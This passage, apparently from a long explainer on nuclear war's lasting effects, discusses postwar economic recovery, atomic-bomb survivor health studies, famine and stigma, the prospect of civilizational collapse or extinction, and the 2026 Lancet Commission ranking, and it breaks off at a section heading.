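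Japan provides strong evidence that bombed cities can regrow. American bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared the populations of 114 cities before and after the war and found that most bombed cities regained their relative size within about 15 years. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also recovered, though Hiroshima took longer. The advantages that had drawn people to these places, such as a harbour or a river crossing, had survived the bombing.

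But Davis and Weinstein measured population rather than living standards, and a destroyed city can regain its share of the population while the whole country is poor. The bombed cities grew partly because people moved or returned from undamaged towns and villages, which was possible only because most of Japan's population had survived. Japan's recovery began in peacetime, with American food aid and, from 1950, large American orders for Korean War supplies.

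West Germany shows how much economic recovery depends on institutions. Despite the bombing, its industry had more buildings and equipment in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the damage. Yet in 1947 that industry produced less than half as much as in 1936. Transport was in ruins, people were hungry, and shopkeepers hid goods because money was nearly worthless. In June 1948 the Western occupiers introduced a new currency and German officials lifted many price controls. Industrial output rose by nearly half in six months.

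The German case supports the optimists' view that an economy can rebound quickly if its factories and skilled workers survive. It also supports their critics' argument that factories alone are not enough. The reform worked because the occupying armies could enforce it, and because the United States, whose economy was undamaged, could send food, fuel and Marshall Plan aid.

Ukraine kept much of its grid working under repeated Russian attacks, partly because its neighbours supplied electricity and foreign donors sent transformers. India and Pakistan could hope for similar help after a regional war. After a full-scale war, the United States and Europe would need transformers themselves. Countries such as Brazil and Australia might still have working industries, but they couldn't replace everything the destroyed economies used to make, and they would face shortages of imported fuel, medicines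 and machine parts. A 2024 study for the Toda Peace Institute found that even New Zealand, remote and well supplied with food, would struggle if trade, finance and digital systems collapsed.

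## What would survivors be less able to do and to be?

Ten years after a nuclear war, a survivor might have enough food and money and still be too ill to work, unable to go home, or shunned by neighbours. Willis and colleagues call such losses reduced human capability. A count of deaths, damaged ecosystems or failed governments would not include them. The best evidence on these losses comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and from people who lived through famines as children.

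### The capability approach

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach in the 1980s because he thought neither money nor happiness was a good measure of how well people live. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* illustrates his objection with the example of a bicycle. Most people can use one to get around, but someone without legs cannot, even if they own one and like looking at it. Reported happiness can also be misleading, because people in terrible conditions often lower their expectations and call themselves satisfied.

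Sen calls the things a person actually does and is, such as being well fed, "functionings". A capability is the real freedom to choose among them. Someone who is fasting may be as thin as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this idea into a list of ten capabilities that she thinks every government owes its people up to some minimum. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment. Willis and colleagues single out four of them:

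- Bodily health includes adequate food and shelter.
- Bodily integrity means being able to move about freely and being safe from assault.
- Affiliation means living among other people and having them treat you as an equal.
- Control over one's environment covers taking part in politics, owning property and seeking work.

Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities because he thinks the people concerned should decide what matters through public debate. Nussbaum treats every capability on her list as essential, so for her a generous food ration can't make up for losing the vote. After a nuclear war, a government following Sen could ask survivors how much freedom they would give up for food, while one following Nussbaum would have to count any fall below the minimum for any capability as an injustice.

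### Cancer among atomic bomb survivors

The main evidence on long-term health is the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for longer than any other study of radiation. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) describes how researchers chose these survivors from those identified in Japan's 1950 census. The study has 120,321 members. About 54,000 were within 2.5 km of an explosion, 40,000 were further away, and the rest were not in either city. Using Japan's family registers, researchers have kept track of all but 0.07 percent of the members.

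Researchers estimated each person's dose by asking where they had been, which way they were facing and what stood between them and the bomb. Doses are given in grays (Gy), which measure the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body. For gamma rays, 1 Gy is about 100 rem. Four-fifths of the members received less than 0.1 Gy.

Leukaemia appeared first, about two years after the bombings, and peaked after six to eight years. Other cancers, called solid cancers, began to rise after about ten years. The table shows rates for the whole period from 1958 to 1998, calculated from the Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Solid Cancer Risks among Atomic-bomb Survivors*. Japan and the United States jointly fund the foundation, which runs the study.

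| Dose (Gy) | People | Solid cancers per 1,000 people | Cancers due to radiation per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005–0.1 | 27,789 | 159 | 3 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 5,527 | 175 | 14 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 5,935 | 193 | 30 |
| 0.5–1 | 3,173 | 217 | 65 |
| 1–2 | 1,647 | 279 | 119 |
| Over 2 | 564 | 328 | 197 |

Over those 40 years, radiation gave cancer to about one person in five in the highest-dose group and about one in 340 in the lowest. Most of the cancers in the table would have happened without the radiation.

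Grant, Brenner and colleagues (2017), in *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors*, extended the count to 2009. Among 105,444 people they found 22,538 solid cancers and attributed 992 to radiation. For people exposed at age 30, a dose of 1 Gy raised the risk at age 70 by 64 percent in women and 20 percent in men. The percentage increase was about a fifth smaller for each decade older a person was when exposed, so it was largest in those exposed as children. The risk was still raised more than 60 years after the bombings. Survivors also had more cataracts and more of some kinds of heart disease.

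These figures exclude anyone who died before the study began in 1950. They also leave out fallout and other residual radiation, which the foundation believes added little because both bombs exploded high in the air. Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*. They studied 43,056 Hiroshima survivors, found more cancer deaths west of the explosion, and inferred from this that men there had received more than 2 sieverts (200 rem) of residual radiation. That is about 100 times the established estimate, according to a commentary on their work, *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*. If people had received that dose within days, many of them should have become visibly ill, so some other difference between the districts seems likelier, though nobody has fully explained the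 pattern.

A war with many ground bursts would expose far more people to fallout than the 1945 bombings did. Their doses would build up over days or weeks, and regulators have generally assumed that a slow dose causes less cancer than the same dose received at once. The Life Span Study can therefore give only a rough estimate of cancers from fallout.

### Exposure before birth

Radiation can harm the mind most before birth. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Mental Disability and Growth Impairment among Survivors Exposed In Utero* reports severe mental disability in 21 of 476 people who received at least 0.005 Gy in the womb (4.4 percent), compared with 9 of 1,068 who received less (0.8 percent). Nearly all the excess came from exposure between the 8th and 25th weeks after conception, with the greatest effect in weeks 8 to 15. Exposure outside the 8th to 25th weeks had no such effect.

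Researchers also found milder losses in these children, whose test scores at age 10 or 11 fell steadily as dose rose. The foundation's *Technical Report No. 7-86* estimates a loss of 21 to 27 IQ points at 1 Gy for exposure in the most sensitive weeks. That would take a child of average intelligence close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Otake, Schull and Yoshimaru (1991) also found poorer school results and more seizures.

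Some of the children had unusually small heads, but this alone was a poor guide to their abilities. Otake and colleagues found that 18 of 30 people with severe mental disability had small heads, but only about a tenth of those with small heads were severely disabled. The rest of those with small heads scored about as well as the whole group, according to the foundation's *Technical Report No. 6-92*.

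These findings rest on a few dozen severe cases, and Kamiya and colleagues warn that hunger and poor sanitation after the bombings could have contributed. Radiation is the more convincing main cause because the harm depended on the exact weeks of pregnancy, whereas women past the 25th week would have gone hungry too. In a city of a million people with 15,000 births a year, about 2,300 women would be in the most sensitive eight weeks of pregnancy at any time.

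### Survivors' children

Many survivors feared they would pass the damage on to children conceived later. The foundation has followed about 77,000 of these children and so far has found no increase in cancer, deaths or common diseases linked to a parent's dose. Kamiya and colleagues caution that the children were on average only 63 in 2020 and are now reaching the ages at which such diseases are common.

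This result does not prove that radiation causes no inherited harm in humans. The geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, predicted from the start that any effect would be too small to detect in a group of this size (Wakeford and Laurier, 2025, *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*). A recent reanalysis of the early birth records found more birth defects and more deaths around birth among children whose parents had received higher doses. But only the link with deaths in the first 14 days was statistically significant, and families who had lived near the explosions were also poorer.

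Genome sequencing can detect changes that don't cause illness. *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans* reports a pattern of mutations in the children of other exposed people. The foundation plans to sequence the genomes of survivors, their partners and their children, which should be a better test. The evidence so far suggests that inherited harm is much smaller than the public has usually feared.

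### Hunger early in life

After a war that cooled the climate, far more children would go hungry than would receive a high dose of radiation. Two famines show that hunger before birth or in infancy can affect people decades later.

In the winter of 1944–45, the German occupiers blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands, and official rations in the cities fell below 1,000 kcal a day. The famine started and ended abruptly in a population that ate fairly well before and after it, so researchers can tell which weeks of pregnancy it affected. In 1972 Zena Stein, Mervyn Susser and colleagues compared the scores of about 125,000 Dutch men on tests taken at their military medical examinations. Men whose mothers had starved during pregnancy scored as well as the others and grew to about normal height.

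Other effects took longer to appear. People conceived at the height of the famine had about twice the usual risk of schizophrenia. In middle age, people exposed to the famine before birth handled sugar less well, and those exposed early in pregnancy had more heart disease. A 2015 study by Robert Scholte and colleagues found that they were also less likely to have a job in their fifties.

The Chinese famine of 1959–61 lasted much longer and struck a poorer population. Yuyu Chen and Li-An Zhou estimated in 2007 that people born in 1959 would have grown about 3 cm taller without the famine, and that survivors worked and earned less. Douglas Almond and colleagues found that people exposed before birth were more likely to be illiterate and out of work as adults. The risk of schizophrenia again roughly doubled.

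The weakest babies died, so the adults whom researchers measured for both sets of results were hardier than average, and the real damage was probably greater than the averages suggest. This bias is hard to remove. However, Chihua Li and L. H. Lumey showed in 2017 that many studies of diabetes after the Chinese famine compared survivors with younger people, who would have had less diabetes anyway. The evidence on height and schooling does not depend on that comparison.

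A famine after a nuclear war would probably be more like the Chinese famine than the Dutch one, because harvests could stay low for years. The Dutch children whose test scores were reassuring had enough to eat soon after they were born.

### Stigma, grief and mental illness

Survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan are called *hibakusha*. Some lost jobs and marriages because employers thought they would fall ill and families feared they would have deformed children, so many hid their past. Some parents hired investigators to find out whether their child's prospective spouse came from Hiroshima. The fear extended to survivors' children, even though they have shown no raised rate of inherited disease.

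The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed about 75 survivors in Hiroshima in 1962. Many felt guilty for having lived when others died, often because they had run past people calling for help from under burning houses. Lifton also described an emotional numbness that protected people at first but later made it hard for them to be close to anyone. His interviews don't show how common these reactions were, but surveys from the same decade found more anxiety and more unexplained physical symptoms among people who had been in Hiroshima or Nagasaki during the bombings than among those who had not.

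This harm can occur without exposure to radiation. In 2011 Yoshiharu Kim and colleagues reported on people who had experienced the Nagasaki explosion from places its radiation didn't reach. More than half a century later, their mental health was still worse than that of similar people who had not been there.

The bombing also orphaned children in Hiroshima, with estimates ranging from 2,000 to 6,500. Many of them were safe in the countryside when the bomb fell, because their schools had sent them there to avoid air raids.

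Stigma might be weaker after a full-scale war, because survivors would not be a small minority in a largely unharmed country. But people from clean districts might still refuse to shelter or marry people from contaminated ones. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, some evacuated children were bullied at their new schools, although their radiation doses had been low.

### Homes, property and a political voice

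The Fukushima accident also shows what people lose when they can't go home. More than 150,000 people left the area, and many stayed away for years. According to official counts, the strain of evacuation and displacement has killed more people in Fukushima prefecture than the earthquake and tsunami did. Most of the people who died from this strain were elderly.

Losing a home does not always make people poorer. Finland resettled about 430,000 people, a tenth of its population, after it ceded territory to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. It gave displaced farmers new land, and economists found that they later earned more than similar farmers who had not been displaced, largely because more of them moved into better-paid work in towns. Measured by income, they gained, but on the capability approach they also lost the choice of staying where they were.

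Finland could do this because it still had a government, land to share out and a record of who had owned what. Without these, displaced people would depend on the goodwill of their hosts. The philosopher John Alexander argues that a freedom that depends on someone else's favour is incomplete. A family that eats because a local commander likes them is less free than one with a legal right to the same ration.

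The survivors of 1945 regained a political voice quite quickly. In April 1946, eight months after the bombing, women in Hiroshima voted in a general election for the first time. Survivors formed a national organisation in 1956, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. However, American occupation censors restricted what survivors could publish about the bombings until 1949, and Japan did not pass a law to pay for their medical care until 1957. The political gains came from reform in a country at peace, and decades of emergency rule could just as easily follow a nuclear war.

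### A generation's schooling and skills

On the morning of the bombing, thousands of Hiroshima's schoolchildren were outdoors clearing firebreaks, and about 6,000 of them died. More than 90 percent of the city's doctors and nurses were killed or injured. Other cities could send replacements then. After an attack on dozens of cities, training new surgeons could take a decade or more, and there would be fewer people to teach them.

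The bombing of Germany shows how interrupted schooling affects a generation. Mevlude Akbulut-Yuksel compared people who had been of school age in heavily and lightly bombed cities. On average, those from heavily bombed cities had 0.4 fewer years of schooling, were about a centimetre shorter and earned 6 percent less as adults. These losses are modest, but Germany soon reopened its schools.

Expertise may be harder to replace than buildings. Fabian Waldinger compared German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that Allied bombs damaged. The bombed departments recovered within a couple of decades, while those that lost scientists were still producing less research in 1980. University science is an extreme case, since a few outstanding people do much of the best work. But the result suggests that a country could rebuild its hospitals long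 before it had enough people to staff them.

### Can anyone measure the loss?

Health researchers have a well-established alternative in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which the Lancet Commission used for its comparison of threats. The calculation is

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose blindness has a weight of 0.2. A man who goes blind at 30 and lives to 70 loses 8 healthy years, while a man who dies at 30 instead of 70 loses 40.

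Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) don't count the harm to a healthy woman whom nobody will marry or employ because she comes from a bombed city. If she becomes depressed, they count the depression but not the rejection that caused it. They would also be the same for two equally healthy populations, one living under a democracy and the other under a military government that forbids people to leave their district.

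Researchers have built measures from Sen's ideas, though these are also incomplete. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The Multidimensional Poverty Index goes further by counting people who lack several basic things at once, such as food, schooling and clean water:

index = share of people who are poor × average share of the basic things they lack

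If 60 percent of survivors were poor in this sense and they lacked half of the items on average, the index would be 0.30. Analysts could estimate the index for a particular war from models of famine and damaged infrastructure. It would omit affiliation and political freedom, for which nobody has a comparable model. The National Academies committee concluded that researchers lack the data, understanding and models to link a given nuclear war to precise effects on society.

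RAND's scale is too coarse to fill this gap. Its middle level, a significant loss of some capabilities, fits both the survivors of Hiroshima and a continent living on rations under martial law. Only the separate ratings for extent and duration would distinguish them. The top level, a complete loss of all capabilities, fits hardly any group of living people, since even prisoners in labour camps have formed friendships and told jokes.

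The capability category also overlaps with the other three. Life is the first item on Nussbaum's list, so every death counts as a loss of capability as well as towards mortality. A confiscated farm is both an economic loss and a loss of control. Analysts can reduce this double counting by using the category only for survivors, and only for losses the other ratings miss, such as stigma, grief and lost freedom.

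Willis and colleagues also warn that social effects may not be proportional to the number of weapons used. This seems right for small wars. One explosion that killed nobody could lead frightened governments to suspend elections and close borders, while a larger exchange between two countries might leave political life elsewhere unchanged. Illness is more predictable, because more fallout causes more cancer and a longer famine stunts more children. The number of weapons would matter more after a full-scale attack on cities, which would leave few places able to send help.

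## Could nuclear war end civilization or the human species?

A nuclear war with today's arsenals would very probably leave some people alive. Even in the Rutgers group's largest famine scenario, which assumes no trade and little adaptation, about 1.3 billion people have food in the second year. It is much harder to tell whether survivors would keep large-scale government, industry and trade, or could rebuild them.

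### Collapse, recovery and survival

Discussions of whether nuclear war would be "the end" often mix three questions: whether civilization would collapse, whether it would recover, and whether anyone would survive. An existential catastrophe in the philosophers' sense includes a collapse that lasts for ever, so

chance of permanent loss = chance of extinction + (chance of collapse with survivors × chance they never recover)

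Suppose a full-scale war had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 30 percent chance of causing a worldwide collapse with survivors, and that the survivors had a 5 percent chance of failing to recover. The combined chance of extinction or failed recovery would be 1.6 percent, nearly all of it from failed recovery. These numbers are invented, but they show that evidence that some people would survive does not settle how bad the war could be.

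Past collapses were regional. When the Western Roman Empire fell, Constantinople and China carried on. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, yet its kingdoms and universities mostly continued. That is encouraging, but the plague left fields, mills and animals intact, whereas a nuclear war could damage them and shorten the growing season for a decade.

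Scouras doubts that the United States would keep functioning as a constitutional republic even after a relatively limited nuclear attack, and thinks a large war could set civilization back centuries. A global collapse, though, would require the failure to spread to countries that were not bombed, such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. That seems unlikely after a regional war, but it is plausible after a full-scale war that produced 150 Tg of soot, because harvests in those countries would fail just as their imports of fuel, medicines and spare parts stopped.

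### Earlier theories of extinction

Before physicists had built a nuclear weapon, they worried that one might kill everyone. Scouras recounts that in 1942 a seminar at Berkeley, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. After the war the fear shifted to fallout. In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, people in Melbourne wait for a radioactive cloud that has already killed everyone in the Northern Hemisphere. In the 1970s the main concern became damage to the ozone layer, and since 1983 it has been nuclear winter.

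Scouras concludes that there is "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives. He suspects that some campaigners have exaggerated the danger because they think it strengthens the case for disarmament. The failure of the earlier theories justifies some scepticism, but it is weak evidence about nuclear winter, which nobody has ruled out in the same way. Scouras's main observation about nuclear winter is that few scientists seem to consider it an extinction threat.

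Ozone loss alone seems unlikely to cause human extinction. Even with the 75 percent loss that Bardeen and colleagues simulated for a full-scale war, people could protect themselves from ultraviolet light with clothing and roofs. Damage to crops that were already growing poorly would be a greater danger.

### Could fallout cover the Earth?

Willis and colleagues test the fallout theory with Feld's estimate of 2,500 square kilometres of lethal fallout from a ground burst with 1 Mt of fission yield. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so covering it would take

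149,000,000 / 2,500 ≈ 60,000 explosions

spaced so that no two plumes overlapped. The world has 12,187 warheads, and most have yields far below 1 Mt. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gives the explosive power of a slightly larger stockpile of 12,331 warheads as 146,605 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kt each, that is about 2,200 Mt.

The table applies Feld's ratio to several totals, on the assumption that all the yield comes from fission, every warhead explodes on the ground and no plumes overlap.

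| Explosive power | Total yield (Mt) | Lethal area (million km²) | Share of the Earth's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies' US-Russian war | 815 | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| All present warheads | 2,200 | 5.5 | 3.7% |
| Largest war in the 1985 National Research Council study | 8,500 | 21 | 14% |
| Enough to cover all land | 60,000 | 150 | 100% |

Present arsenals fall short by a factor of about 27. The true shortfall is larger, because none of these assumptions would hold in a real war and many people would be indoors. The world's arsenals peaked in 1986 at more than 60,000 warheads, but most of those were also much smaller than 1 Mt.

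Fallout that spread around the whole planet would be too thin to kill everyone. If radiation dose scales with fission yield as it did in past weapons tests, 2,200 megatons of fission would give people an average of about 2.4 rem, while a lethal dose is several hundred rem.

The calculation covers only existing weapons. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs wrapped in cobalt could produce fallout that stayed dangerous for years, and that enough of them might kill everyone. No country has announced that it has such a weapon.

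### Islands, coasts and food stores

The case against extinction by cold and hunger depends mostly on geography. All nine nuclear-armed states are in the Northern Hemisphere, and so are most of the likely targets. Soot would spread south too, but the Southern Hemisphere is mostly ocean, which cools more slowly than land and keeps nearby coasts milder.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked for places where a whole society might keep working through a nuclear winter. Their 2022 study compared 38 island countries on 13 factors, including food, energy and manufacturing. Australia and New Zealand did best, while Iceland, Vanuatu and Solomon Islands also looked promising. New Zealand exports so much food that its people would have enough even if its harvests fell by 61 percent. But it depends on imported fuel and machinery, and it closed its only oil refinery in 2022.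 Australia has more industry and energy, but it hosts American military facilities that an enemy might attack.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about New Zealand and south-eastern Australia. He thought they would probably escape direct attack and the worst of the cold, and could keep much of their technology and many of their institutions. The famine models give this some support, although Australia's good result in the 150 Tg case depends heavily on spring wheat.

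Survivors with boats and fuel could also fish. Even if the wild catch fell by a fifth, it could supply the whole diet of about 30 million people, though it would do very little to feed 8 billion.

In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched how societies might recover from catastrophes, considered much worse disasters that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people. Even the last would leave about 800,000 survivors. Rodriguez thought it unlikely that humanity would go extinct in the following decades, because the survivors would be scattered in many groups, all of which would have to die out.

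She also pointed out that stored food and goods last longer when fewer people share them. Grain stocks that would feed the world for 2.4 months would feed a tenth of the population for two years, or a hundredth for 20 years if the grain didn't spoil. These figures overstate how much would remain, because people who later starved would have eaten much of the grain first. But survivors would inherit tools, clothes and more houses than they could use.

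A species can recover from a small population. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand in about the 13th century probably numbered a few hundred, and they had around 100,000 descendants when James Cook arrived in 1769.

People have survived very large natural disasters. About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano in Sumatra produced one of the largest eruptions of the past few million years. At Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, archaeologists found microscopic glass from Toba in layers that show people living there before, during and after the eruption, using stone tools and eating shellfish. Toba is an imperfect comparison for nuclear war, because researchers disagree about how much it cooled the climate, and the cold may have passed faster than it would after a full-scale war.

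Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 150 Tg simulation, also considered extinction very unlikely when a blogger asked him in 2012. His view deserves weight because he helped produce one of the bleakest forecasts of nuclear winter, so he had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

### Reasons for caution

The cooling in the largest simulations is about 15 times as great as the cooling after the Pinatubo eruption, and no one has observed anything like it. In 1983, 20 scientists led by the biologist Paul Ehrlich concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". They assumed larger arsenals and used simpler climate models than researchers do now. Newer models have removed some of the uncertainty, but most have not been compared with one another at these extremes.

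A shared error in the models would weaken the argument from scattered groups. If each of ten groups had an even chance of dying out and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead there were a 2 percent chance that the cold was so much worse than predicted that no group could cope. The risk would then be at least 2 percent, however many groups there were. Refuges protect well against local bad luck but much less against a mistake about the whole planet.

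Other disasters could also strike while people were weak. A pandemic might spread through hungry refugees, or one of the combatants might release a biological weapon. Survivors could also fight again. If countries used only half their available weapons, as the National Academies committee assumed, thousands of warheads could remain, some perhaps under commanders who no longer answered to any government. A second attack could hit the ports and farms that had escaped the first.

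Ord worries that a new arms race could produce many more weapons than exist today. Reassuring conclusions based on the stockpiles of 2026 would not apply to a war in 2090 between countries with ten times as many warheads.

Brian Toon has compared nuclear winter with the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago and wiped out about three-quarters of species. In 2017 he, Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated the climate after the impact, assuming that fires put 15,000 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, the amount they estimated from the rock record. In the simulation, continents cooled by as much as 28°C and oceans by 11°C, and for more than a year there was too little light for photosynthesis. Other researchers think dust or sulphur from the rocks contributed more to the cold than soot did.

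The comparison shows that blocked sunlight can cause a mass extinction, but not that a nuclear war could block enough of it. The 2017 simulation used 100 times as much soot as the full-scale war scenario. With that scenario's 150 Tg of soot, crops still produce about a tenth of their normal calories and phytoplankton growth falls by about half, so food chains are badly damaged but keep functioning.

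Small mammals, birds and turtles survived the asteroid, but hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kg did. Humans are well above that weight, but unlike the dinosaurs, they can store grain and light fires. The *Medical Journal of Australia* article warns that using even part of today's arsenal could cause a "severe mass extinction event". Humans could survive such an event even if many other species died out.

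### The Lancet Commission

On 11 October 2026, at the World Health Summit in Berlin, the Lancet Commission named only two threats that might cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, for example to create biological weapons. The Commission used the phrase "extinction potential" but considers both outcomes improbable, according to Dockrill (2026) in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. Its concern about nuclear conflict is famine from blocked sunlight, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), a bdnews24.com news report.

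According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission's researchers imagined a plausible best and a plausible worst future for each threat and calculated

avoidable loss = healthy years lost in the worst future − healthy years lost in the best future

They added up the expected loss to 2100 in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The results form a pyramid, with the two possible causes of extinction at the top and 15 "major catastrophic threats" below them, each with an avoidable loss of more than 1 billion DALYs. For comparison, COVID-19 caused a loss of about 500 million.

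*《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the Commission's figures for nuclear conflict as about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs. If the death toll is also an expected value, it is an average weighted by probability, not the toll of a typical war. A 2.5 percent chance of a war that killed 5.3 billion people would give about the same average as a certain war that killed 133 million.

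Obesity has a much larger avoidable loss than nuclear war, 23.1 billion DALYs, but is in the lower tier because it can't kill everyone. The ranking by healthy years therefore measures something different from the label "extinction potential". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 confuses the two in its headline, which translates as a claim that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. Its evidence is AI's slightly larger health loss, 10.4 billion DALYs, which is not a probability of extinction. The losses for different threats also can't be added together, because one person's ill health can count under several of them.

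The evidence for the extinction label is mostly expert judgment. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) reports that the Commission had no historical record to model and drew on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Both groups put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Natalia Kanem, one of the Commission's two chairs, called the risk "non-zero", which is a very weak claim.

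The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable this century. By Willis and colleagues' figures, an asteroid big enough to cause global devastation hits Earth about once in 10 million years, a chance of roughly 1 in 130,000 over 75 years. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, a 1 in 200 chance over 75 years. Leaving out supervolcanoes is therefore reasonable only if a supereruption would be very unlikely to kill everyone, as the evidence from Toba suggests.

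Willis and colleagues' RAND chapter on nuclear war finds extinction unlikely with existing arsenals. This is compatible with the Commission's finding, since an unlikely outcome can still have a probability above zero. The chapter covers the next 30 years, as Congress requested, while the Commission considered the next 75, which leaves more time for arsenals to grow. The chapter is the better guide to what present weapons could do, because it works through physical mechanisms such as fallout, whereas the Commission relied on forecasts.

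However, the RAND report's summary table is not entirely consistent with the chapter. It lists the possibility that "severe ecological damage could result in human extinction" among the most significant consequences of nuclear war. The two can be reconciled, because the table gives the worst outcome the researchers could imagine and the chapter assesses how likely it is. But an official who read only the summary could easily conclude that RAND considered extinction a serious prospect.

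### What survivors would have to rebuild with

People who rebuilt after a collapse would have large advantages over those who built the first civilizations. They would know that germs cause disease and that electricity can drive a motor. Millions of books would survive, many far from any target. Survivors would also have domesticated crops and animals that took thousands of years to breed. More than a thousand gene banks store seeds, and the vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds duplicates of over a million samples. When the Syrian civil war cut researchers off from a collection near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. They could do this because they still had aircraft, money and farmland away from the fighting, which survivors of a nuclear war might lack.

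Survivors could get metal more easily than the first miners did, because ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Making aluminium from scrap takes about 5 percent of the energy needed to make it from ore.

Fuel is the more serious problem. Early industrial Britain used coal from shallow seams, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Survivors with hand tools could not drill in deep water. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that enough accessible coal remains for a second industrialisation, but that burning it now reduces humanity's chance of recovering from a collapse. Dams, wood and wind could replace some of the coal. Brazil still makes part of its iron with charcoal, though it relies on modern plantations and lorries to do so. Scarce fuel would probably slow recovery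 rather than prevent it.

Population growth could also take a long time. The number of years needed to grow from N₀ people to N at a yearly rate r is

t = ln(N / N₀) / r

If 80 million people survived, that would be about 1 percent of the present population. Growing by 1 percent a year, they would take 250 years to reach a billion, the world population in about 1800. At 0.1 percent a year, which is faster than the average before industrialisation, it would take 2,500 years. But industry doesn't need a billion people, since Britain had only about 10 million when its factories began to spread.

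Small, isolated groups can lose skills that larger ones keep. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this had happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. The island's few thousand people stopped making bone tools and some kinds of clothing, which he attributed to having too few skilled people to learn from. Other researchers dispute his explanation. In a clearer case, people in Greece stopped writing for about 400 years after the palace states collapsed around 1200 BC. They then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, but survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no literate neighbours to learn from.

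The history of technology gives mixed evidence on whether recovery is inevitable. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, so survivors who had forgotten it could probably discover it again. Sustained industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and other countries copied it. Knowing that industrialisation is possible would help survivors greatly, but it may also require courts, credit, trade and political stability, which would take much longer to restore than a steam engine.

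A collapse that left Australia or Argentina working would be much easier to recover from than one that left only scattered villages. A working state could train engineers, keep power stations running and send seed to its neighbours. Preparation could improve the odds of recovery, and Willis and colleagues list stockpiles of food and medical supplies among the measures that would help.

### Would a recovered world be as good?

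Some philosophers think that even if civilization recovered, the loss could be permanent, because the new civilization might have much worse values or politics. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and depended partly on particular campaigners and events. If so, a new civilization might become rich without ever abolishing slavery. A brutal regime could also use later technology to stay in power indefinitely.

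Some evidence suggests that hardship makes societies less tolerant. In 2011 the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues compared 33 countries and found that those that had experienced more food shortages, invasions and natural disasters had stricter social rules and punished people more harshly for breaking them. This is a correlation, and many other differences between the countries could explain part of it.

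Catastrophe can also lead to reform. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came three years after the Second World War, and West Germany and Japan both became stable democracies. Both did so under occupation by democracies, and after a full-scale nuclear war there might be no such occupier.

The argument also depends on the present course being worth keeping. Someone who thinks today's institutions are likely to lead to disaster might hope that survivors would choose better ones, although billions of deaths would still be terrible. The result would depend partly on who survived. New Zealand, Australia, Iceland and Uruguay are democracies, so they might pass on elections and independent courts, but only if they kept them through years of rationing, closed borders and perhaps military rule.

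## How likely is nuclear war?

Nobody knows the chance of a nuclear war to within a factor of ten. Willis and colleagues found estimates for this century that run from negligible to more than 80 percent. The estimates vary partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they mean different things by nuclear war. One may be thinking of a single bomb on a battlefield and another of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Researchers mainly make these estimates by counting past wars and near misses, breaking the path to war into steps, asking experts, or running forecasting tournaments.

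All four methods have too little evidence to work with. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how several conflicts could turn nuclear, but its committee declined to say how large the risk from any of them was. A second National Academies report with the same title (2024) explains that the uncertainties are large because direct experience and statistics are sparse.

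### Counting wars and near misses

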